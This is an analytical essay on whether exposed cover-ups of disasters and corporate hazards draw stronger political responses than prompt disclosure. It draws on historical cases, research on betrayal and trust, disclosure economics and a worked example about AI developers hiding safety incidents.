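# When an exposed cover-up strengthens the political response to a disaster

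## What an exposed cover-up adds to a disaster

In a cover-up, people deliberately hide a harmful fact that they should have reported. Governments and companies have covered up reactor accidents, epidemics, dangerous products and failed safety inspections. When a cover-up is exposed, which can take days or decades, the public and politicians can respond to both the harm and the fact that somebody hid it.

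A cover-up makes the response worse while it lasts, because people can't flee a danger they haven't heard of and a parliament can't legislate against it. Dmitry Chernov and Didier Sornette examined about 25 such cases in *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (2016), including the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

People remember several exposed cover-ups as turning points. The Soviet government at first kept quiet about the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986, and within months states had agreed on a duty to notify one another of nuclear accidents. Chinese officials understated the spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2003, and the World Health Organization afterwards gained new powers. The exposures may not have caused these changes, since both hazards crossed borders and perhaps the same agreements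 would have followed if officials had been honest from the start. More generally, Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From Crisis to Reform?*, treat it as an open question why some crises lead to reform "whereas so many others do not".

These older cases are the main evidence on whether governments would respond more strongly to an accident that an AI company hid and that later leaked than to one the company reported at once.

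### The event, the hiding and the exposure

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plant in the southern Urals that made material for nuclear bombs. The tank's cooling had failed and, according to Thomas Rabl on the Environment & Society Portal (2012), nobody had noticed. Within days the authorities ordered peasants to slaughter their livestock and bury their crops. They evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages, home to over 11,000 people, without giving an official reason. By 1960 the CIA knew clearly what had happened but kept it secret, partly to protect the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, an American nuclear site. The Soviet government admitted the explosion only in June 1989, nearly 32 years later, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Even then Tass, the official news agency,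 claimed that there had been no casualties, although Soviet sources in a CIA file, public since 1977, had spoken of hundreds of deaths.

A hazard event is the accident, outbreak, defect or harmful practice itself, apart from what anyone said about it. In this case, it is the explosion and the fallout. Concealment means knowingly withholding, understating or falsifying information about that event from people entitled to have it. By this definition, nobody concealed the failing cooling system, because nobody knew of it. The concealment began once officials knew what had happened and moved villagers out without telling them about it.

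Chernov and Sornette use "concealment" to include cases where complexity or miscommunication keeps facts from the people who need them, although deliberate secrecy makes up a surprisingly large part of their evidence. The narrower sense, which covers only deliberate secrecy, suits this question better because the anger at issue is a response to being lied to. It is also harder to apply. Outsiders find it hard to tell an organisation where warnings get lost from one where managers hide them, and managers who hide warnings have good reason to blame confusion.

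Honest uncertainty is also different from a cover-up. Officials in the first days of an outbreak may say that they see no sign of spread between people, believe it, and turn out to be wrong. Whether they deceived the public depends on what they knew when they spoke, not on what was learned later.

The facts of a disaster can come out in three ways. In prompt disclosure, the responsible party reports the event soon after learning of it. In delayed disclosure, it reports the event much later, which doesn't necessarily prove intent to conceal, because lawyers can be slow to decide and investigations take time. In exposure, concealed information becomes public against the wishes of those who held it.

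Real cases can be hard to classify in these terms. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist who had emigrated, exposed the Mayak explosion in the 1970s (in 1972 according to the Los Angeles Times, 1976 according to Rabl). The Soviet statement of 1989 therefore mostly confirmed what readers in the West could already know, although it looks like a very late disclosure.

### What people hide

Cover-ups also differ in the kind of fact they hide, and this changes what the same case would have looked like without a cover-up.

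Some officials hide a disaster while it is still happening, as with Mayak, Chernobyl and SARS. Each day of silence leaves people in danger and gives outsiders time to discover the truth through radiation detectors or sick travellers. It is easy to picture the honest alternative, in which the same explosion happens and officials announce it that evening.

Other cover-ups hide a hazard before it has caused a disaster. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), for example, falsified safety records at its nuclear plants, and this came out in 2002, nine years before the Fukushima disaster. Such an exposure reveals forged records but gives the news no victims to show. The tobacco companies fit this pattern only partly. They concealed what their own researchers had written about the dangers of smoking and disputed those dangers in public, but people could already see smokers dying.

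In some cases, the deception is itself the offence. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test lasted. Without the deception, the cars would have failed the test. This makes it unclear what "the same event, promptly disclosed" would mean. It could mean that Volkswagen confessed in the week after the first sale, or that it never hid the emissions, in which case no regulator would have allowed the cars on the road. A harsh response to such a case is partly punishment for fraud, so it is weaker evidence of what hiding an accident would do.

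### Focusing events, and the condition that a cover-up breaks

Political scientists call an event that pushes a problem to the front of politics a focusing event. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984 and used it loosely, for disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in *After Disaster* (1997). *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, lists his conditions: the event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls or could fall on a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously". Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

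The last condition matters because officials who learn of a disaster when everyone else does get no head start in deciding what it means. A cover-up breaks this condition by definition, because someone in charge knew first. Read strictly, the theory therefore seems to exclude disasters that were covered up.

There is some evidence that Birkland's condition is too strict if it means that officials and the public must discover a disaster at the same time. DeLeo and colleagues tested COVID-19 against Birkland's conditions and found that it didn't meet this one. American health officials were working on the virus at least a week before the general public knew of it, and widespread coverage began only in February and March 2020. The pandemic still came to dominate the agendas of Congress and the press, so simultaneous discovery can't be necessary for attention, at least when the harm is that large.

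In *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) drop the condition altogether, along with the requirement that the harm be concentrated, in what they call a "friendly amendment". Their example is the 2008 financial crisis, which focused politics on financial regulation even though Goldman Sachs knew that the market was falling well before the public did. On their account, an event has this effect when it gathers public attention around a specific occurrence and elites have trouble controlling how the media frame it.

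The amendment seems right for cover-ups, but treating the exposure as a second event with its own date, sometimes years after the hazard event, achieves most of the same result. Birkland's word "policymakers" includes both the officials who hid the accident and those who didn't know about it. The ministry that hid it knew early, but legislators, judges and neighbouring governments often learn of it from the newspaper when the public does. For them, the exposure can be as sudden as an earthquake. For example, the release of a tobacco company's internal memos has a specific date, even though the news that smoking kills emerged gradually.

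The amendment also risks making the definition circular. Birkland's conditions describe the event, so a researcher can check them without knowing what happened next. Culpepper and colleagues define a focusing event partly by its consequences: it draws public attention and shapes opinion in ways that propel the issue onto the agenda. Used carelessly, this definition classifies exposures according to whether they moved politics. Birkland's word "potential" is worth keeping for this reason.

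Some exposures have little effect. Under the definition that Culpepper and colleagues adopt, a scandal requires a transgression, its public revelation and intensive coverage driven by disapproval. An exposed cover-up meets the first two conditions but may not receive the coverage. In their survey experiments, reading about a scandal raised support for regulation, but participants were given the coverage to read, so the experiments did not test whether an exposure would attract it. When Medvedev described the Mayak explosion, US government laboratories issued statements playing down its seriousness.

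Evidence of a cover-up, however, makes it very hard for officials to say that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, a defence that, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, shifts the blame from human failing to chance. *Conclusions* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2008), the closing chapter of a book on the politics that follows crises, describes how much the aftermath depends on which account of the causes prevails. Blame falls on lower-ranking officials if leaders are thought never to have heard the warnings, but the aftermath can grow into a full political crisis if they are thought to have heard them and chosen not to act. A leaked memo showing that a minister saw the warnings may settle which account the public believes.

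### Grading the response

A government can fall without any rules changing, so "turning point" and "political crisis" are too vague for comparing cases. Boin and colleagues instead score 14 cases separately on what happened to the leaders and what happened to policy. After dioxin contaminated food in Belgium, ministers resigned and the governing parties lost an election, but policy changed only slightly. In Norway, after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the prime minister and foreign minister admitted errors and escaped lasting damage, while the government proposed a major overhaul of its crisis response.

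A count of the cases in their table suggests that damage to leaders and policy reform are loosely related. Leaders were damaged in seven of the 14 cases, and five of those seven also brought policy reform. Of the seven cases in which leaders escaped damage or gained, two brought reform. According to the chapter, the cases are not a systematic sample, so these counts are only an illustration and can't be used to estimate rates.

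A scale with five grades keeps a resignation from passing as a reform:

1. Attention: press coverage, hearings, an official inquiry.
2. Dismissals: resignations, lost elections, the removal of officials or executives.
3. Lawsuits and penalties: damages, fines and prosecutions under laws that already exist.
4. New domestic rules: statutes or regulations that change what others must do, or that give a regulator new means of checking.
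5. International obligations: treaties or binding regulations that place duties on states.

The grades are ordered by how far the response reaches beyond the people who covered up the facts. A dismissal affects one office and a fine affects one company, while a rule binds every company in the country. A response with wider reach isn't necessarily more costly or better. For example, a fine of several billion can hurt more than a vague statute. A single case may also produce responses at several grades and skip others.

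Some responses seem to merit a higher grade than they do. After a hall collapsed in Israel, a commission urged major restructuring but no policy changed, so the case is graded as attention. New legislation isn't proof of reform either. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven federal laws that the United States passed on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. The laws paid for relief, testing and care and loosened the terms of existing programmes, but none was designed to prevent the next pandemic, so they fall short of the fourth grade. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 clearly reaches it. The act passed after the spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ended a long deadlock in Congress, and it substantially changed the rules for preventing and handling spills. The spill was public from the start, so a disaster can reach the fourth grade without a cover-up.

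### Two questions that sound alike

If a company hides an accident and a newspaper exposes it, is the political response stronger than if the company had reported the accident promptly? Historical cases provide some evidence, but it is always imperfect because we can't observe how people would have responded to a prompt report. Concealment also tends to increase the harm, for example when families stay in a contaminated district or infected people board aeroplanes. A tough response may then be mostly a reaction to the extra harm rather than to the lie.

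A cover-up that is never exposed draws no public response. Whether concealment leads to a stronger response on average than prompt disclosure therefore depends on the strength of the response after exposure multiplied by the exposure probability, the chance that a concealed incident ever becomes public. It also depends on how long exposure takes. The Mayak explosion could not affect public opinion abroad for well over a decade because the public there had not heard of it.

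Exposed cover-ups could strengthen the political response to a disaster even if the average cover-up does not. Famous cases make it easy to confuse these two claims, because all of them were exposed and most of those exposures had consequences. We can't tell from them how many other cover-ups are still secret.

In some cases, an exposed cover-up can easily draw a stronger political response than prompt disclosure would have. A company that quickly reports an accident, explains it and announces a fix may get only brief coverage in the business pages. Culpepper and colleagues expect journalists to give their limited attention to shocking corporate revelations, and a company's own report is seldom shocking. But according to research that DeLeo and colleagues review, single events tend not to create openings for new policy, however they become public. Openings are more common as experience with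 a problem accumulates. If that holds here, even disclosures that get little attention help make new policy possible, and hiding an incident does harm that a later scandal doesn't fully undo, because legislators see an incomplete record of accidents for as long as the secret lasts.

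## Betrayal and outrage when a hazard was hidden

An exposed cover-up may provoke a stronger response partly because people get angrier when somebody hid the danger from them. They rely on companies, inspectors and health ministries to guard against hazards they can't check for themselves, so they take fewer precautions. If one of these protectors causes harm, or knows of it and keeps quiet, people who find out resent both the damage and the betrayal by somebody who owed them protection. They can feel bitter about the betrayal even when the damage is small.

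Hiding the harm probably makes the second complaint worse. It is evidence of intent, since forging a safety record is a deliberate act, and it deprives people of the chance to protect themselves.

In the 1980s Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, used observations like this to build a general account of how the public reacts to danger. He argued that experts use "risk" to mean how much damage is likely, which he called hazard. The public also responds to outrage, his term for whatever else makes a situation upsetting. His slogan was that risk equals hazard plus outrage. He thought outrage rises when people didn't choose the risk, when somebody else controls it, when it seems unfair and when they distrust those in charge. A cover-up affects most of these at once. For example, people can't choose to accept a risk they haven't heard of.

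Sandman's formula is a way to sort reactions, not to calculate how much secrecy raises outrage or how outraged people must be before they demand new laws. Experiments on betrayal and jury awards give some idea of both.

### When the protector does the harm

In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff introduced the term "betrayal aversion" to consumer research, meaning a special dislike of harm that comes from the person or thing that should have prevented it. In some of their studies, participants judged similar crimes by different offenders and saw more betrayal in treason by a military officer than in treason by an orchestra conductor, as Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015) recount in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*. Participants also felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidental failures with the same consequences, and set heavier hypothetical punishments for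 the intentional betrayals, according to Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) in *Betrayal Aversion*.

Koehler and Gershoff also asked people to choose between two cars that differed only in their air bags. Drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying in a serious accident. In the second car the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. Most people preferred the first car, although the second was almost twice as safe. They accepted an extra risk of death about 100 times as large as the air bag risk they avoided.

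The two researchers used the same scenario in later work. According to a Newsday column, most participants switched to the safer car when they read that the extra 0.01% came from other factors that increased the force of the air bag, not from the air bag itself. The risk of death was the same in both versions, so the change must have come from who or what seemed to be at fault.

These choices show that people care about a protector's duty, but because an air bag can't lie, they don't show how much worse it is when the protector hides the harm. They were also hypothetical choices about future risks, whereas an exposed cover-up makes people angry about something that has already happened.

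In *Safety First?* (2011), Koehler and Gershoff reported five studies of what weakens betrayal aversion. The groups ranged from 120 to 246 volunteers, according to *Time*. Betrayal aversion fell when the product failed to act instead of causing harm directly, when participants saw positive imagery or a picture of the risks, and when they chose for somebody else.

Two of these results may matter for cover-ups. If failures to act feel less like betrayal, silence should provoke less anger than forged records or false assurances, even when the public ends up equally ignorant. Legislators mostly decide for other people, so they may feel a betrayal less strongly, and be less angry about it, than the people who lived beside the plant. Both inferences are guesses, since the participants were choosing safety products.

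Betrayal aversion isn't obviously a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had cited it as a moral rule of thumb that can lead people astray, and Koehler and Gershoff (2005) defended it in a reply titled *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*. Choosing the deadlier car is hard to defend if only survival counts, but there is a better case for punishing a protector who lied, because other protectors will notice the punishment.

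### Betrayal aversion in games with strangers

Economists use "betrayal aversion" in a different sense, which comes from games played for real money. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether people treat trusting a stranger like any other gamble. The first player in their trust game could take a safe option that gave both players $10, or leave the decision to an anonymous partner. The partner could then choose $15 for each of them, or betray the first player by taking $22 and leaving $8.

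Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked first players for a minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of meeting a trustworthy partner at which they would give up the safe $10. The partners separately stated what they would do. If the share of trustworthy partners was at least as high as the first player's number, the partner's decision determined the payments. Otherwise, both players got $10. First players learned the true share only after naming their number and couldn't influence it, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

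The researchers compared the answers with those in a "risky dictator game", which kept the same payments for both people but used a lottery to decide between the $15 and $8 outcomes. Somebody who cared only about average winnings would answer 2/7, or about 0.29, in either game. The average answer in the 145-person experiment was 0.32 when a lottery decided and 0.54 when a person did. Only nine of the 31 partners were trustworthy.

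Bohnet and colleagues give a formula that turns this gap into a cost of betrayal. Set the value of receiving $15 at 1, the value of receiving $8 by bad luck at 0 and the value of the safe $10 at *s*. In the lottery, the minimum acceptable probability is then simply *s*. Suppose that betrayal makes the $8 outcome worse by an amount *b*. A player is now indifferent between trusting and playing safe at the probability *p* for which

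*p* − (1 − *p*)*b* = *s*, which gives *p* = (*s* + *b*) / (1 + *b*).

The two averages, 0.32 for *s* and 0.54 for *p*, give a *b* of about 0.48, so being betrayed would hurt about half as much as the $7 loss that comes with it. This figure is rough because it treats the averages of two groups as one person's answers.

Bohnet and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, which brought the total to 833 people. Across the six countries, players wanted the probability of a good outcome to be 15 percentage points higher when it depended on a person than when it depended on a lottery. The gap ranged from 8 points in Brazil to 25 in Oman, and in Brazil and China it was too small to rule out chance.

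Later studies have cast serious doubt on this result. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) argue in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* that the gap could arise without any aversion to betrayal. Players name their number before they know the odds, and many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. The original design assumes that this makes no difference, which is true only if players consider each possible value of the odds separately. Li and colleagues cite many experiments in which people don't reason this way.

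Their own experiment, with 248 students in Rotterdam, separated betrayal from the ordinary unpredictability of other people. Some students bet on a card from a deck whose mix they didn't know, some on which snack a partner would pick, and some on what a partner would do in a trust game. The students disliked the unknown odds of the cards but showed no such dislike when the outcome depended on a partner, even when the partner could betray them.

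Other researchers have found the opposite of betrayal aversion. Fetchenhauer and Dunning, in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (2012), gave some participants a 46% chance of getting their money back, and these participants took the risk more often in a trust game than in a lottery. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (2020), ran two studies with 841 participants in which the chances looked equally good in both kinds of game. Again, people risked their money more readily on a person than on a lottery. The proposed explanation is that people feel uneasy showing distrust, even towards somebody they doubt.

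Averages may also hide large differences between people. Aimone and colleagues had 56 students play both versions of the game. The odds they demanded differed between versions by only about 4 percentage points on average, but about 45% demanded better odds from a person than from a lottery, 32% demanded better odds from the lottery and the rest made no distinction.

All this weakens the trust games as evidence for a link between betrayal and politics, but it doesn't refute Koehler and Gershoff's findings. A stranger in a laboratory has promised nothing, unlike a nuclear inspector, who has a duty that everybody knows about. The games also measure people's willingness to take a risk in advance, whereas anger at a cover-up comes afterwards.

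Aimone and colleagues describe a trust-game design that shielded players from learning whether their own partner had betrayed them. Players trusted more often under this protection, and when they could choose whether to know, 46% avoided finding out. Part of the pain therefore seems to come from discovering the betrayal, as one would expect if exposure sets off the reaction. In one such experiment, partners also betrayed far more often when the other player wouldn't learn of it.

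### From outrage to punishment

Experiments with mock jurors come closer to politics than experiments on choosing between cars, because juries turn anger into a penalty. In American courts, jurors can award punitive damages on top of compensation when they find a company's conduct outrageous. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein gave about 900 Texas residents who were eligible for jury service invented cases of people injured by products. Some participants rated how outrageous the company's conduct was, some rated how severely the company should be punished, and others set punitive damages in dollars.

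People agreed closely on which companies had behaved worst and which deserved the most severe punishment, but their dollar awards varied enormously. The researchers attribute this variation to the dollar scale. A rating scale has a top and a bottom, but an award can be any size, and nobody tells jurors what sum counts as severe. Two equally angry jurors can therefore name sums that differ by a factor of a hundred.

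Political responses may have a similar problem. Voters could agree that a cover-up was disgraceful without agreeing on whether it calls for a resignation, a fine or a new law. If so, two exposures that cause the same outrage could lead to responses of very different strength, depending on which proposals are available, and a huge fine would not show that the public was unusually angry.

The same experiment varied how badly the victim was hurt. This made little difference to how outrageous participants found the conduct, but it did affect how much money they wanted the company to pay. People apparently judge the conduct largely without regard to the damage, but consider the damage when they set the penalty. Forged inspection records that have hurt nobody could therefore cause outrage and still bring only a mild response.

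The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested another source of anger in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a case in which a car's design had led to deaths. In some versions, the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save. The mock jurors gave the company no credit for this comparison and tended to punish it for making one, although a regulator might want a careful company to do so. They also awarded more when the company had put a higher value on a life, even though a higher value should make a company more willing to pay for safety. Viscusi suspected that jurors used the company's figure as a starting point for their own.

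This makes the effect of a cover-up hard to measure, because leaked documents often reveal both that managers hid a danger and that they had weighed it against money. Viscusi's jurors reacted to the weighing, even though the case didn't depend on any concealment. Some of the fury over a leaked memo might therefore have followed even if the company had published the memo itself. The finding also suggests why companies hide such analyses or avoid making them, even when the analysis would have led to a safer product.

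### Holding the harm constant

A direct test would have two groups read about the same accident, with the same deaths and prior warnings. In one version, the company reports the accident the next day. In the other, it hides the accident until a newspaper finds out, but the secrecy causes no additional deaths. Participants then say whether they want dismissals, fines or new laws.

None of the experiments described so far measures the effect of hiding an accident. Koehler and Gershoff kept the harm the same in their comparisons of crimes and varied the offender's duty to protect. In the trust games, the payments are identical and only the source of the outcome changes, either a lottery or a person. Kahneman and his co-authors varied the severity of the injury, and Viscusi varied whether the company had analysed the risk. Together, these studies make it plausible that people would react more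 strongly to an accident that was hidden.

Sandman and several colleagues came closer to the right comparison in 1993, in experiments with invented newspaper stories about a chemical spill. Readers judged the same spill riskier when the story described an unresponsive agency and angry residents than when the agency was helpful and the residents calm. But the agency's behaviour and the residents' mood changed together, so it isn't clear which of them affected readers. Being unhelpful is also a milder fault than a cover-up. And the experiments measured how dangerous the spill seemed, which may not predict whether people want a new law. Experiments on self-disclosure, in which an organisation either reports its own failing or leaves others to reveal it, are closer still, although they mostly measure trust.

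A clear difference between the two groups could appear either because people punish deceit or because they are lenient toward a company that owns up. Wang (2007), in *Punishing deception and rewarding honesty*, questions the common assumption that punishment is the stronger effect. The distinction matters for policy because, if honesty mainly earns leniency, a cover-up gets the response the accident deserved, and prompt disclosure gets a weaker one.

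Outside the laboratory, betrayal also depends on earlier trust. People who always assumed that a ministry or a tobacco company was lying may be harmed by the lie, but they can hardly feel betrayed by it. The emotional reaction should therefore be strongest where the public most trusted those responsible. That anger may also last. *Insights into the Experience of Brand Betrayal* (Reimann et al.) examines customers who feel that a brand has broken a moral obligation to them, for example by being dishonest, and concludes that this does longer-lasting damage than ordinary dissatisfaction. Lasting anger would be more useful to reformers, because legislation often takes years. But it would still have to turn into support for particular rules, whereas a customer who feels betrayed can just buy from somebody else.

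## What a revealed cover-up implies about risks still hidden

An exposed cover-up also gives people who feel no anger a reason to respond more strongly. Suppose a nuclear plant has filed 50 clean inspection reports and one turns out to be forged. The other 49 may well be true, but they came from the same managers, so a regulator can no longer rely on them. The plant is as safe as it was the day before, but the regulator now has reason to think it is more dangerous and to inspect it more closely.

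If the managers had reported the fault themselves, the regulator would still have learned of it and would also have had some reason to believe their other reports.

### Estimating what is still hidden

An invented example gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose there are two kinds of AI developer. Candid developers report 95% of their safety incidents and concealing developers report 20%. Outsiders can't tell which kind a particular developer is, but they think it 80% likely to be candid. They therefore expect it to report

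0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 20% = 80% of its incidents.

Then a newspaper exposes an incident that the developer hid. Candid developers hide only 5% of their incidents, while concealing developers hide 80%. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that this developer is candid falls to

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 20%.

The share of incidents that outsiders expect it to report falls too, from 80% to

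0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 20% = 35%.

Now suppose the whole industry has reported 8 incidents. Before the exposure, outsiders expected developers to report 80% of incidents, so they estimated that 10 had occurred. If they now expect every developer to report only 35%, they will estimate about 23. Their estimate of unreported incidents will have risen from 2 to about 15, although the newspaper exposed only one.

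Most of this increase comes from suspecting the whole industry. If ten developers have the same number of incidents and each one's honesty is unrelated to the others', exposing one gives no evidence about the other nine, and the estimate rises only from 10 to about 11. Suspecting every developer makes sense if they are very similar, perhaps because they all face the same commercial pressure and the same weak rules. But then 23 is only a rough compromise, since 8 reports would mean about 8 incidents if all developers were candid and 40 if all were concealing incidents.

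The example is also too simple. Companies may report minor incidents and hide embarrassing ones, so a count could understate how serious the hidden incidents are. The calculation also assumes that every hidden incident is equally likely to come out. If developers that often hide incidents are better at keeping them secret, an exposure is weaker evidence that the developer is one of them. A developer that has just been caught may also start reporting more, because journalists are watching it.

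The effect also depends on what outsiders believed beforehand. If they were 99% sure that the developer was candid, one exposure lowers the reporting rate they expect only from 94% to 85%. If they thought there was a 20% chance it was candid, the rate falls from 35% to 21%. By this calculation, an exposure changes opinions most when people trusted the developer fairly well but not completely, although the sense of betrayal should be strongest in those who trusted it most.

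### Trust asymmetry

In the example, outsiders need almost two honest reports to make up for one exposed concealment, because candid developers almost never hide an incident, while even concealing developers report some. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) made the broader claim that people build trust slowly but a single mishap or mistake can destroy it. He called this trust asymmetry.

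Slovic and his colleagues asked people how 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its management. Participants rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the survey's archived record, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Eiser and White reanalysed the data in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006). They found that, on a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07.

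Among the individual items, falsified records and a covered-up problem were some of the most damaging to trust, while a serious accident that the plant had brought under control did little harm. News that there was no evidence of the plant withholding information barely raised participants' trust, and raised it less than nearly any other good news.

Slovic suggested that bad news has more effect than good news partly because it usually concerns a definite incident, such as an accident or a lie. Good news is vaguer. For example, it is hard to say how many positive events one day of safe operation includes.

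Later researchers have questioned how general the asymmetry is. Many people already disliked nuclear power, so the bad news may have had more effect because it confirmed what they believed. *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) tested this by attributing the same 12 events to either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed more favourably.

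The same problem affects a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) again found that negative events influenced trust more than positive ones, but they pointed out that most of the British public already opposed the technology. This difference could therefore arise because bad news is inherently more influential or because people more readily accept news that fits their opinions.

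In two surveys about the nuclear and food industries, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that both the kind of news and people's existing trust in the industry mattered. According to Eiser and White, participants who distrusted the nuclear industry found bad news about it more informative than trusting participants did. This doesn't fit the calculation above, in which people learn little from bad news about a source they already distrust. People seem to hold on to their opinions more than they would if they followed Bayes' theorem.

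Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster, and they contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. If even Chernobyl changed so few minds, exposing a cover-up probably won't turn an industry's supporters against it. The political effect of the exposure may depend on people who had no firm opinion.

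The effect on trust also depends on the type of information. When White and Eiser sorted Slovic's items into single events and standing policies, they found that bad events lowered trust more than bad policies (5.10 points against 4.35), but good policies raised it more than good events (3.64 against 2.50). This suggests that a company that has lost trust can't easily win it back with a few good deeds. In Slovic's list, the item that raised trust most was a local board with the authority to close the plant. People who distrust the managers can still trust such a board, because it doesn't depend on the managers' honesty. So the calm response to a cover-up is also a demand for outside checks, which could become new rules.

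### Admitted and hidden errors

None of this separates the effect of hiding an error from the effect of the error itself. Eiser and White tried to separate the two using eight invented events at a nuclear plant. Managers either judged the danger correctly, raised a false alarm or missed a real danger, and were either open about it or not. On average, trust rose slightly, by 0.22 points, when they were open and fell by 0.80 points when they weren't.

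Trust fell steeply only when the managers missed a danger and weren't open about it. Participants were much more forgiving when the managers admitted in a press statement that they had wrongly ignored signs of corrosion in a storage tank, which led to a toxic release. Trust even rose when the managers openly admitted a false alarm.

However, the open and hidden versions sometimes described different events. In the open false alarm, a faulty warning system led managers to shut down the plant and warn residents. In the hidden one, managers evacuated employees because of a suspected fire and didn't inform the neighbours. Some of the difference may therefore come from the incidents themselves.

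A follow-up study is relevant to the step from one developer to the whole industry. When a doctor, for example, wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants lost trust in that doctor and, to a lesser degree, in doctors generally. These results, which Eiser and White called preliminary, support some generalisation from one source to others, but less than the jump from 10 incidents to 23 requires. The evidence that openness matters is firmer. White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, combined three experiments and four surveys by two research teams and confirmed that people judge hazard managers partly on how open they are.

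### What silence implies

A regulator can sometimes learn from a company's failure to report. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that silence may not protect a company with something to hide. Their argument requires that companies can't lie, that disclosure costs nothing and that everyone knows the company has the information.

Suppose companies have danger scores from 0 to 10, with every score equally common. If the public assumes that silent companies average 5, every company with a lower score gains by publishing it. The remaining silent companies now average 7.5, so those with scores between 5 and 7.5 gain by publishing too. This continues until every company except the most dangerous has a reason to publish, so the public can infer that a silent company is the most dangerous one.

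Real managers keep quiet much more often than this. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why they do so even when the information, such as a forecast of annual earnings, would be useless to competitors. In his model, the public can't be sure that the manager knows anything. If half of the companies in the example have never measured their danger, a silent company may not know its score. Companies that know their score is above about 5.9 then stay silent, because the public assumes a silent company's score is about 5.9. If only a tenth of companies don't know their score, the public assumes a silent company is more dangerous, and only those that know their score is above about 7.6 stay silent.

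Exposing one company's cover-up can affect others that nobody has caught. Leaked files may prove that a company had measured a danger it claimed to know nothing about. If outsiders conclude that its competitors have probably measured it too, those companies will find it harder to claim ignorance convincingly, and more of them will have reason to publish what they know.

This reasoning fails when companies can lie, since a forged safety record looks like good news. It also fails when telling the truth would hurt a company, for example by helping people sue. And the public must know that there is something to ask about. The villagers near Mayak had never heard of the explosion there, so they could hardly infer anything from the lack of a report on it.

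Even when people know that a report is missing, they often aren't suspicious enough of whoever withheld it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, set up a game in which one player could reveal or withhold information and another had to guess it. The first players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers were too trusting about what they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback. The first players predicted this fairly accurately, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

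An exposed cover-up provides this kind of feedback. If people had trusted silence too much, part of their reaction to the exposure is an overdue correction. But the players needed repeated feedback, and exposures are rare, so people may well become too trusting again.

### Confessing first

Lawyers and public relations consultants have long advised clients to reveal damaging facts before somebody else does. Researchers call this "stealing thunder". Experiments in law, marketing and psychology show that it usually makes people judge the wrongdoer more kindly, as Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) report in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*.

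In the main experiment of a series of six, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted a donation from a prohibited source. Either an oversight committee or the politician revealed the donation. In some versions, he also explained why he was confessing or how his team had found the mistake. Across the six experiments, people who gave such explanations seemed more trustworthy and credible than those who only confessed, but no more expert. A company can therefore gain something by confessing before it knows all the facts of an accident.

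*Softening the blow* (2013) found that confessing first helped only companies that already had a poor reputation. This fits the earlier calculation. If outsiders think a developer is only 20% likely to be candid, one honest report raises the reporting rate they expect from 35% to about 61%. If they think it is 80% likely to be candid, the expected rate rises only from 80% to 91%, because they already expected honesty.

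*An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found an advantage to confessing first when a brand had done something immoral, but none when its product had harmed people. If that is right, a company that promptly reports a dangerous defect may get less credit than one that confesses to misconduct. People's view of the company's motive also matters. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that confessing first worked on participants who weren't explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them.

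These experiments only partly resemble a cover-up. A committee can reveal an improper donation that nobody hid, so the experiments often compare two sources of disclosure rather than honesty with deceit.

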